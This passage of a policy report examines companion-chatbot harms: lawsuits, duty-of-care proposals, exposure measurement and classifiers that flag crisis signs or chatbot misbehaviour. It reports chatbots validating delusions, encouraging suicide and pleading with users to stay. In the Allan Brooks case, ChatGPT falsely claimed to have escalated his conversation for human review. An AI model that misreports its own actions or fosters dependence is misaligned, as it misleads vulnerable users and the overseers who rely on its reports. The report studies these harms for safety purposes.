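In a civil case, the family has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. An earlier illness therefore does not defeat a claim, though the company can argue that the illness caused the harm instead.

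Population statistics would rarely settle the matter for one person. Suppose heavy use multiplies the risk of suicide by *R*. On the usual simplifying assumptions, the share of deaths among heavy users that the use accounts for is

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If heavy use raises the risk by 10%, *R* is 1.1 and the share is about 9%. The share exceeds 50% only if heavy use more than doubles the risk. No study has measured *R* for chatbots.

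Transcripts can provide more specific evidence, such as the advice that Shah and Morrin's patient cited when he refused treatment. The family must also link the harm to the company's particular failure. It is hard to prove that a missing break reminder caused a death, because the user might have ignored one, but easier to argue that detailed advice on a method made a difference.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had taken charge of the person's care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. An AI company could argue that it owes its users no more than a pastor owes the people he counsels. But a user's family can distinguish its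 case from *Nally* by showing that the chatbot actively encouraged suicide rather than just failing to refer the user for help.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards on self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that he broke its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. The terms-of-use defence depends partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse, since manufacturers generally remain responsible for misuse they should have expected. The case was still active in San Francisco in spring 2026, according to Particle News.

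Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from people who survived delusions or other breakdowns, including Allan Brooks, a Canadian who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. All seven allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Brooks had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so OpenAI will find it harder to blame an existing illness in his case than in many others.

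Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies. A deception claim usually depends on whether the company misled consumers, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

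Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. The settlements meant that no jury or higher court decided the main questions of causation. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally suspends lawsuits against a company and puts claimants among its other creditors, so a family that proves its case may still collect little.

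### The case for an open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want legislators to go beyond rules on particular harms. In their view, the main problem is the power a company gains when people become attached to something it controls. The company profits from long and intense use, while families and health services bear much of the burden when it goes wrong, a situation they compare to pollution. A rule on suicidal content does not change that incentive. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds a similar gap in the New York and California laws, which leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide.

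An operator in New York could display every notice the law requires and still design its companion to sound hurt whenever the woman in the example logs off. The duty that Fraser and colleagues propose would also require the operator to act in her best interests. It would still have to follow specific rules, but doing so would not be enough to show that it had met the duty. Legislators could also ban the hurt tone specifically, as they have begun to do for minors, but companies can invent new tactics faster than legislators can list them.

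Critics can fairly object that nobody knows what such a duty would require. Researchers have not found a harmful number of minutes, and how warm a chatbot should be depends partly on who is using it. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to resist liability that has no clear limits. They acknowledge that similar pressure led the UK to turn its planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them. They suggest limiting the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness, with guidance that regulators and industry develop together, but they leave the full theory for later work.

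China's experience suggests that vague rules can lead companies to withdraw services. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. Just Security reports that on the day the Measures took effect, both shut down the companions their users had built, while some smaller apps kept theirs running. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures for unclear definitions and for grouping vulnerable people crudely, without considering their mental state. Companies that cannot tell which relationships the law allows may find it safest to offer none, even to people who benefit from them.

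But China's rules differ from the duty of care that Fraser and colleagues have in mind. A regulator in China can stop a service for encouraging dependence, whereas under a duty of care a court would ask whether the company had acted reasonably. The company could then defend a milder measure by showing that removing companions would hurt people who rely on them, though the threat of large damages might still make it overcautious. The objection that the duty is vague is weakest against the duty to investigate, because a company can measure how people use its chatbot, look for signs of harm and act on what it finds before anyone has settled how much warmth is too much.

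## Recording how much emotionally intense interaction a user has had

A deployer already has most of the data it needs to measure exposure, because its servers log the time of every message. It can use those times to work out how long, how often and how late at night someone talks. Measuring intensity is harder, because a person or another model has to read the messages. The deployer can learn very little from the logs about whether the chatbot has taken the place of sleep or time with friends.

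| Measure | Example: the woman going through a divorce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | She used the chatbot for 40 hours in March | Whether she wrote about the marriage or a budget; time when the app was open but she was cooking |
| Turns | She sent 60 messages on Sunday | Whether they were one-word replies or long confessions |
| Sessions per day | She opened the chatbot four times on Monday | How long or intense each visit was; the count also depends on how long a pause ends a session |
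| Time of night | Most of her messages come after 11 pm | Night shifts, a new baby, or insomnia that began before the chatbot |
| Change from her own baseline | Her use has tripled since February | Use that was heavy from the first day; the reason for the change |
| Emotional content | She writes mostly about loneliness | Distress that she doesn't put into words; the difference between fiction and real feeling |
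| Displacement | She has stopped phoning her sister | Nearly everything, unless she mentions it or someone asks |

### Why minutes alone say little

The time a user spends talking to a chatbot and the number of messages they send measure different things. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 107 people set goals with a chatbot's help. Those who talked for longer felt more accountable for their goals, while those who sent more messages set more specific goals. Neither measure predicted how much progress people made. The correlations were weak and goal-setting is not emotional support, but a deployer can easily record both time and messages.

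Total time also mixes emotional conversations with everything else. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied the donated histories of 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. Among the 195 with at least moderate symptoms, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among the others. For most of these people, total monthly minutes would mainly reflect their other uses of ChatGPT.

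A few minutes of personal conversation a day, too little for any plausible time limit to affect, may be enough to change where people look for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how preferences changed during the 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants said at the start and end whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither preference changed much. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topic probably caused the difference, though stated preferences may not match what people later do.

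A deployer therefore needs a separate measure of emotional content, and its accuracy depends on the classifier used. Role play is a particular problem on companion apps, because a deployer that scores it for intensity could mistake a character's grief for the user's. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 41 of 155 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users because those 41 consisted solely of role-played stories, in which a character's words may not reflect the user's own state.

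### Late nights and lost company

Night-time use is easy to record but hard to interpret. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with at least moderate depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the others. The data don't show why, though the researchers mention insomnia, caregiving and shift work as possible reasons. A nurse who has always written at 3 am after her shift is probably in a different position from someone who started writing at that hour last month. The deployer also needs the user's local time, because a server in another time zone could record an afternoon conversation in Sydney as night-time use.

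Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe how to distinguish problematic use from frequent use by looking for loss of control, negative consequences and displacement of valued activities. For teenagers, they ask whether a chatbot companion displaces sleep, schoolwork and offline relationships. Nguyen and colleagues warn that transcripts may not show displacement unless the user mentions it.

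The simplest approach is to ask users how much time they spend with other people in person, as Zhang and colleagues did in their survey of Character.AI users. A chatbot could occasionally offer an optional question such as "How many evenings did you spend with friends or family this week?" Some users would ignore it or find it intrusive, and others would guess. Even so, rough answers would be better evidence than an exact message count of whether chatbot use is displacing time with other people.

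### How often people use a chatbot, and for how long

The companion chatbot laws in China and several US states count hours within a session, but how often people use a chatbot may be more informative. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, and the researchers correlated these ratings with four aspects of use. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

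| Aspect of use | Correlation with self-reported dependence | Typical answer, 74 dependent users | Typical answer, 216 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| Change over time | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Time since first use | 0.21 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent users |
| Session length | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent users |

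The result supports counting visits, but it doesn't show that frequent use causes dependence or that long sessions are harmless. Participants often described dependence as constant use, so some may have called themselves dependent because they used chatbots all day. Both groups typically chose the second-lowest of seven options for session length. If long sessions were rare, the survey could provide little evidence about their effects.

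The kind of dependence also matters. Many of the 74 described relying on chatbots for schoolwork, coding or decisions, but only five used them for companionship, and most disagreed with statements about being emotionally dependent. Milton and colleagues do not consider their findings sufficient grounds for immediate policy changes.

All of these answers were also self-reports, which can differ from the logs. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how 52 people sought judgments and decisions on personal matters, using ChatGPT or Claude histories they had donated. Only 12 correctly identified the role in which they used AI most often. The errors concerned the kind of use, not the amount, but they are a good reason to check the pattern that Milton and colleagues found against logs.

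In usage logs, ordinary sessions are also much shorter than some legal thresholds. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyses the full histories of 36 US undergraduates, whose sessions averaged 13.2 minutes. China requires a reminder after two hours. The data end in January 2024, so they may not represent current use.

### Comparing users with their own past

A baseline is a person's usual level of use over some earlier period. A rise from 20 minutes a week to nine hours may be worth a closer look, even though nine hours is usual for another user who has spent that long on novel-writing every week for a year. But in the histories that Cheng and colleagues collected, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, so a deployer that compared people with their use a year earlier would flag a large share of its users.

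If the deployer instead updates the baseline every week, a slow rise may never look unusual. The deployer could compare the past week with both the previous two months and an older period, which would reveal sudden and gradual changes. New users have no baseline, so the deployer has to rely on other measures for them.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, explain why it matters when a user mentions a problem, as well as how often. A simple count would not distinguish someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation, and may just be exploring the subject, from someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks, and may have a more persistent problem.

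Mitchell and colleagues propose combining conversation logs with validated questionnaires that users repeat over time. They also suggest looking for inflection points, where a measure such as expressions of distress starts to rise much faster. This is a proposal for research and has not been tested as a warning system, and nobody knows how often such a point would precede harm. Questionnaires could also follow users after they stop using a companion, when there are no new conversations to log. If some users get worse after stopping, as Deng and colleagues suspect, that is when the deployer would most need information.

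### What noise dose offers, and where it fails

Occupational safety specialists already combine time and level in one number for noise. They calculate a worker's daily dose as

*D* = 100 × (*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + …)

where each *C* is the number of hours spent at one noise level and each *T* is the number of hours allowed at that level. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a limit of eight hours at 85 decibels, and halves the time for every three decibels above that. Four hours at 88 decibels therefore gives a dose of 100%, as do two hours at 88 followed by four at 85. Three decibels is about a doubling of sound energy, so the dose is in effect time multiplied by energy.

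The same idea could help a deployer compare a short, intense conversation with a long, mild one. But emotional conversation, unlike loud noise at work, can comfort someone, and a recently bereaved person may want several such conversations in a week. Noise limits are also based on studies of hearing loss, while researchers have not established a safe level of emotional conversation with a chatbot.

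Measurement also differs, because a decibel meter gives the same reading whoever is in the room, while the intensity of a conversation is a matter of judgment. More intense conversations also may not have a greater effect, since attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The noise formula can therefore be used to keep a running total of exposure, but not to set a limit.

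### A worked example of an exposure score

The following score is an unvalidated illustration. It multiplies each day's minutes by an intensity from 0 to 1, adds the result to the running total, and lets past load halve every seven days:

today's score = yesterday's score × 2^(−1/7) + minutes × intensity

The factor 2^(−1/7) is about 0.906, so roughly 9% of the total fades each day.

Suppose a man has a single two-hour session at an intensity of 0.8 after a row with his brother. His score is 120 × 0.8 = 96, and it falls to 48 a week later if he doesn't use the chatbot again. The woman going through a divorce writes for 90 minutes every night at an intensity of 0.7, which adds 63 to her score each time. Her score reaches about 334 after seven nights and 501 after 14. It levels off near 668, where it fades by 63 a day, the same amount she adds.

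A reminder after two hours of continuous use would appear just as the man finished and would never appear for the woman, although she spends ten and a half hours a week with the chatbot. Her conversations may be helping her through the divorce, so those hours don't prove that she is at greater risk, but a rule that counts only continuous use gives the deployer no reason to find out whether she is.

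The numbers depend heavily on arbitrary choices. If past load halved every 14 days instead of every seven, her score would level off near 1,304. If the classifier rated her conversations at 0.5 instead of 0.7, her score would level off near 477. Nine hours at an intensity of 0.1 and one hour at 0.9 also add the same load, 54, though few people would worry about them equally.

Nguyen and colleagues object to combining different kinds of overreliance in a single score, because deferring to a chatbot's judgment and preferring it to other people involve different mechanisms. Their objection also applies to a single score for emotionally intense interaction. A deployer that uses one should keep the separate measures and treat a high total as a reason to look at them. Before relying on the score, it should check whether the total predicts users' later wellbeing any better than minutes or frequency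 alone.

### Keeping exposure records private

A record showing that the woman writes about her marriage on 26 nights a month could help a deployer protect her, but her husband's lawyer might also want it for a custody dispute. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if companies keep persistent profiles of users or reuse the information to personalise the product or increase engagement.

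A deployer can reduce the risk by storing less. To update the score above, it needs only yesterday's total and today's load, so it can delete each day's figures after adding them. After ten weeks, less than 0.1% of a day's load remains in the total. A second total that fades more slowly could serve as the baseline.

An app could keep both totals on the user's phone and contact the server only when the totals require a response. But this would undercount interaction for people who switch between a phone and a laptop, and it would protect only the totals. If the model runs on the company's servers, the messages still pass through those servers and may stay in the chat history.

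The tool Cheng and colleagues built is a partial example. It sent participants' messages to Google's Gemini model for labelling but did not store them. Participants then downloaded a file of labels, timestamps and totals, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it with the researchers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, in which a device adds random errors to its data before sending them. A company can then estimate how many of its users write to the chatbot every night without knowing reliably whether any particular person does. This suits research on a whole population, but the company could not use the data to decide which users should get a reminder.

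Limits on how exposure records are used matter as much as limits on how they are stored. Shi and colleagues point out that companies already have incentives to increase time spent, message volume and return visits. An exposure record contains much the same data, and a company could use a list of its most attached users to find likely subscribers. A deployer should keep exposure records away from its advertising and growth teams and forbid anyone from using the records to train the chatbot to hold attention. Shi and colleagues go further and want regulators to require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics altogether.

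Users should also be able to see their own record. Data protection law in the EU and the UK generally gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include a score linked to an account. Some companies already show users part of this information. In July 2026 Anthropic launched Reflect, a dashboard for Claude. Bonifacic (2026) compares it to a phone's screen-time tool in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*. It covers up to a year of use, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A Claude új funkciója a Spotify Wrapped és a digitális jóllét szerelemgyereke*.

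InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (2026) reports that Claude's Reflect dashboard shows the topics a user discusses and the days and hours when they use Claude. It also offers optional quiet hours and break reminders. Anthropic says it does not use the dashboard's data for other purposes. Sensitive conversations appear only in general terms, and conversations linked to health tools do not appear at all. This protects a user's privacy if a partner glances at the screen, but it makes the dashboard least detailed about the conversations most relevant to emotional exposure. The dashboard did not show time spent at launch, though Anthropic planned to add it later.

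Seeing the record can surprise people. After Cheng and colleagues showed participants how often they asked AI what to think or do, one wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Of the 52 participants, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they intended to ask it for fewer judgments and decisions. The study did not check whether they later did.

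## Detecting warning signs across conversations

A record of exposure can show that the woman going through a divorce writes every night, but not whether she is in danger. To check, a deployer can use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier can flag signs of crisis in users' messages, such as suicidal thoughts, or risky behaviour in the chatbot's, such as pleading with a user not to leave. The choice affects which dangers the deployer will miss and how much damage a false alarm does.

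### Users' messages or the chatbot's replies

Nguyen and colleagues defined 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting a companion decide whether a reaction was justified, and looked for them in users' messages across 114 Replika and Character.AI transcripts. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, while signs of harm linked to the companion appeared in 10.5%. A deployer that intervened at the first such behaviour would therefore intervene in most of these conversations, and at most a sixth of those interventions would be in conversations with signs of harm. Five transcripts contained 61% of the flagged messages, so intervening only after repeated flags would affect far fewer conversations.

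Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They never detected the other two, in which users compulsively returned to the companion or wrote that they did not need to talk to other people. The data contained only six examples of these, too few for a fair test, but these two behaviours are the closest to loss of control and displacement. The models could also read up to five turns after the message they were judging, which a live system cannot do.

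*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim et al., 2026), argues for classifying the chatbot's replies instead. Whether a conversation harms someone depends on circumstances that aren't in the logs, but the replies are, and they are the part a developer controls most directly. Mistakes are also less serious, because wrongly flagging a reply might lead to an unnecessary correction, while wrongly flagging a person might lead a stranger to read her messages. OpenAI similarly uses AI judges to look for misbehaviour by its models across millions of conversations.

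However, a user can be in danger even when the chatbot behaves well. Sophie Rottenberg was suicidal when ChatGPT advised her to see a professional and make a safety plan, and a check for chatbot misbehaviour would have found little wrong with that advice. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) therefore used a general-purpose language model to check both sides of a conversation for signs of one-sided attachment. In 30 dialogues written by Claude, the model found such signs on either side, sometimes in the user's first message. Because the dialogues were invented, this shows only that the method is feasible, but the case for reading both sides is sound.

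### Microsoft's two-step detector

Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a judge could recognise in a single reply.

| Behaviour | Example that counts | Example that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | A wish to keep existing | A summary of the debate about AI consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | A memory of childhood | A clearly framed story about someone else |
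| Claiming a body | "I am sitting next to you" | A statement that it searched the web |
| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | A request to stay because it would be lonely | A neutral offer to continue later |
| Encouraging users to replace people | A claim to be better than the user's friends | A suggestion that it can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Support for one particular decision |
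| Encouraging privacy violations | Instructions for secretly tracking a partner | Advice about the user's own accounts |

Labelled examples of such replies are scarce, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.2 to write messages designed to provoke each behaviour. They sent these mainly to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, and collected 47,062 replies. GPT-5.4.2 then judged the replies three times for nearly every behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Even with this provocation, only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

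The detector first converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A simple statistical model then uses these numbers to estimate how likely each behaviour is, which takes very little compute. The researchers set this model's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the examples in a development sample. GPT-5.4.2 checks only the replies that pass the threshold, and the detector flags those in which it also finds the behaviour.

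The researchers tested the detector on hand-labelled replies it had not seen before. Averaged across the eight behaviours, precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 0.86 and recall (the share of real examples found) was 0.76. The cheap model alone scored 0.76 and 0.74, and the judge alone scored 0.80 and 0.78. The combination therefore raised fewer false alarms than the judge alone, with 73% fewer calls to the judge. All versions did worst on claims of emotion, perhaps because "I'm happy to help" is hard to distinguish from a claim to be happy.

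The saving was larger on WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with older OpenAI models, because suspicious replies were rarer. Checking 10,066 replies for eight behaviours would take about 80,500 judge calls, and the first step cut that by 97.1%, to about 2,300. At that rate, a deployer could practically check every reply. But the published flag rates for WildChat conflict. The detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged only 0.4%, even though the detector flags a reply only when the judge agrees. The judge's decisions vary a little when repeated, but hardly enough to explain the difference, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

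Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detector on 6,237 replies from the *DelusionEval* data, which come from people who reported harm. It flagged 14.9% of them. After a flagged reply, the next one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same behaviour, and the effect was strongest for attachment. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

This doesn't show that one bad reply leads to the next, because the comparison is with the average across all conversations. If a chatbot plays a lovesick character in only some conversations, flags will cluster in those conversations even if they occur at random within each one. The cause matters less for monitoring, because counting flags will identify those conversations either way.

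No one has tested whether these clusters predict harm to users. The eight behaviours also leave out much of what went wrong in the documented cases, such as endorsing a delusion or discussing methods of suicide. A chatbot could tell a man every day that he had made a world-changing discovery without triggering this detector, because agreement counts only when the chatbot promises it in advance. The 28 codes that other researchers applied to harmed users' logs cover more of this conduct, but models apply some of them unreliably.

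### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
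| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*. The estimates therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added to get a total.

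OpenAI says the figures come from an initial analysis and may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. It also warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when a condition is this rare. The statement gives no error rates for the detection system, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's May 2026 update on sensitive conversations describes acute cases as rare but gives no new percentages.

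### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a deployer has a million users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis, a base rate of 0.15%. Its detector has 90% recall and 99% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of the users in crisis and doesn't flag 99% of the others. A second check, with 90% recall and 95% specificity, then examines everyone the detector flagged.

| | All users | Flagged by the detector | Still flagged after the second check |
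|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| Not in crisis | 998,500 | 9,985 | 499 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 | 1,714 |
| Share of flags that are correct | | 12% | 71% |

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not in crisis, but there are so many of these users that the errors make up 88% of its flags. The second check removes most of these errors, but also a tenth of the true cases the detector found. Together, the two steps miss 285 of the 1,500 people in crisis.

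The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both misread the same crime novels and song lyrics, the second might wrongly confirm half of the false alarms instead of a twentieth, and only 20% of the final flags would be correct. Microsoft's detector has some of this risk because its cheap model learned mostly from labels by GPT-5.4.2, which is also the main judge. A person, or a model from another developer, would be a more independent second check.

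The problem is worse when a detector classifies single messages. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a detector with the same 90% recall and 99% specificity would be right about less than 1% of the messages it flagged. Published accuracy figures can obscure this. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn that the resulting precision does not apply to ordinary conversations. In their full data, users claimed that only the companion could meet their needs in about one user message in 800.

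False alarms also build up over time. If a deployer ran the first check every week and its errors fell at random, about 41% of users who were never in crisis would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the check would probably keep flagging the same people, such as a novelist writing a suicidal narrator.

The same arithmetic shows why prevalence estimates are fragile. A company that estimates a condition from the number of flags has to correct for the false ones:

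true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags about 1.13% of users and has a false alarm rate of 1%, which gives a true share of 0.15%. If the company mistakenly put the false alarm rate at 0.9%, it would estimate the true share at 0.26%.

### Fiction and hints

Role play can cause a classifier to raise false alarms or miss real warning signs. On Replika conversations that users had posted to Reddit, Microsoft's judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body. Of these, 77.1% contained actions between asterisks, a common way to write stage directions, compared with 25.1% of the replies it did not flag. Akpinar and colleagues had left role play out of their training data and could not tell whether the judge had found real claims or misread stories. The two-step detector had an estimated precision of 76% on these conversations,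 compared with 97% on a small set of replies to people who reported harm.

But a deployer can't ignore fiction, because people may express real intentions through a character. Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT while it played a therapist called Harry, and a filter that skipped every conversation with an invented persona would have missed hers.

Hints are difficult for the opposite reason, because they give a classifier little to detect. If the woman writes "I just want to be done with all of it" the night before a court hearing, she may mean the divorce or her life. A list of alarming words would miss the message, and a model given only that message would have no information about the hearing. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint. A deployer can lower its threshold to catch more of them, but will then flag more people who are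 only tired of legal proceedings. Asking her what she means may resolve the ambiguity faster than adding another classifier.

### Warning signs in separate conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard that carries over from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes if a serious safety concern makes them relevant. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

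In OpenAI's internal tests that spread warning signs across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT still failed. The summaries scored a fairly high 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, but an error in a summary may affect how the chatbot responds to someone in several later conversations.

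The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. To detect delusions or emotional reliance, a deployer could keep dated counts of flags by type and look for repetition over weeks, without storing what the user wrote.

### What happened to Allan Brooks's warnings

The case of Allan Brooks shows that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that his delusional spiral with ChatGPT lasted about three weeks and took up more than 300 hours and a million words. That is about 14 hours a day, so even a simple count of minutes would have made him stand out.

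Adler analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His analysis shows that OpenAI had the means to notice the problem, but not that anyone saw a flag at the time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that the company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

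When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the case for human review. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether automatic flags exist. Such false assurances are dangerous because users who believe them may not look for help elsewhere.

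Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team and described a severe psychological impact. The team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. When he asked the team to escalate his case to the trust and safety or legal team, he received a general message about chatbot errors. He then sent more detail and files of excerpts, but again no reply addressed them. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company has since improved how the chatbot responds to distress.

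### An action, an owner and a deadline

OpenAI had a detector, a support team and a detailed complaint from the user, but no working process for passing warnings from any of them to someone who could intervene. A deployer should therefore decide what a flag will lead to, who is responsible for that step, and how soon it must happen before it switches on a classifier. The following plan is an illustration, and no study has tested its deadlines.

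| Warning | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several flagged replies in one conversation | Correct the chatbot's behaviour | Automatic system, with an engineer on call if it fails | Before the next reply |
| Explicit plan for suicide | Read the surrounding messages and decide whom to involve | Clinician on duty | 15 minutes |
| User reports psychological harm | Answer personally and pass the evidence to the safety team | Head of support | One working day |
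| New model version doubles the rate of flags | Find the cause, then fix or withdraw the version | Head of model safety | Two days |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes part of a process for detecting warning signs across conversations. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers look at the surrounding messages and patterns over time. They can dismiss a case or pass it on for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and reviewers detect acute distress. OpenAI does not give a deadline for any of these steps.

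Press reports suggest that delays and failures are a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that the alerts to parents had failed.

If the service in the worked example had 800 million weekly users instead of one million, about 1.4 million people a week would remain flagged after both checks. At ten minutes per person, the company would need about 5,700 full-time reviewers for this one category. To reduce that number, it could raise the threshold and miss more people in crisis, or leave the milder cases to automated responses. Deliberately choosing either option would be easier to defend than letting a backlog build up that reviewers never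 clear.

### Strangers reading private conversations

Human review also means that employees or contractors read messages that people believed were private. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. That purpose differs from preventing suicide, but users cannot easily tell for which purpose their messages are being read. Someone who suspects that strangers are reading may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the detector would lose the signs it depends on.

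Akpinar and colleagues advise companies to validate detectors on synthetic and existing research data instead of routinely reading flagged conversations. They also recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they are no longer needed. But real conversations differ from test data, as the role-play errors show, so a company that never reads any may not notice that its detector has stopped working. It could ask some users for permission to review their conversations, though volunteers may differ from other users.

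They also warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations. A deployer that followed this advice could use Microsoft's detector to correct its chatbot, but not to decide that the woman going through a divorce needs help. To decide that, it would have to classify her own messages and, in serious cases, have someone read them. An automated second check would reduce the intrusion. In the worked example, it cuts the number of users not in crisis whose messages a reviewer would open from 9,985 to 499 per million.

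## Setting limits on time and messages

Limits on time and messages work without interpreting what users write, so they also reach people whom a classifier misses. They range from a break reminder, which users can dismiss, to a hard cap, which they cannot. The table lists six options from weakest to strongest.

| Limit | Who has used it | Trigger | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
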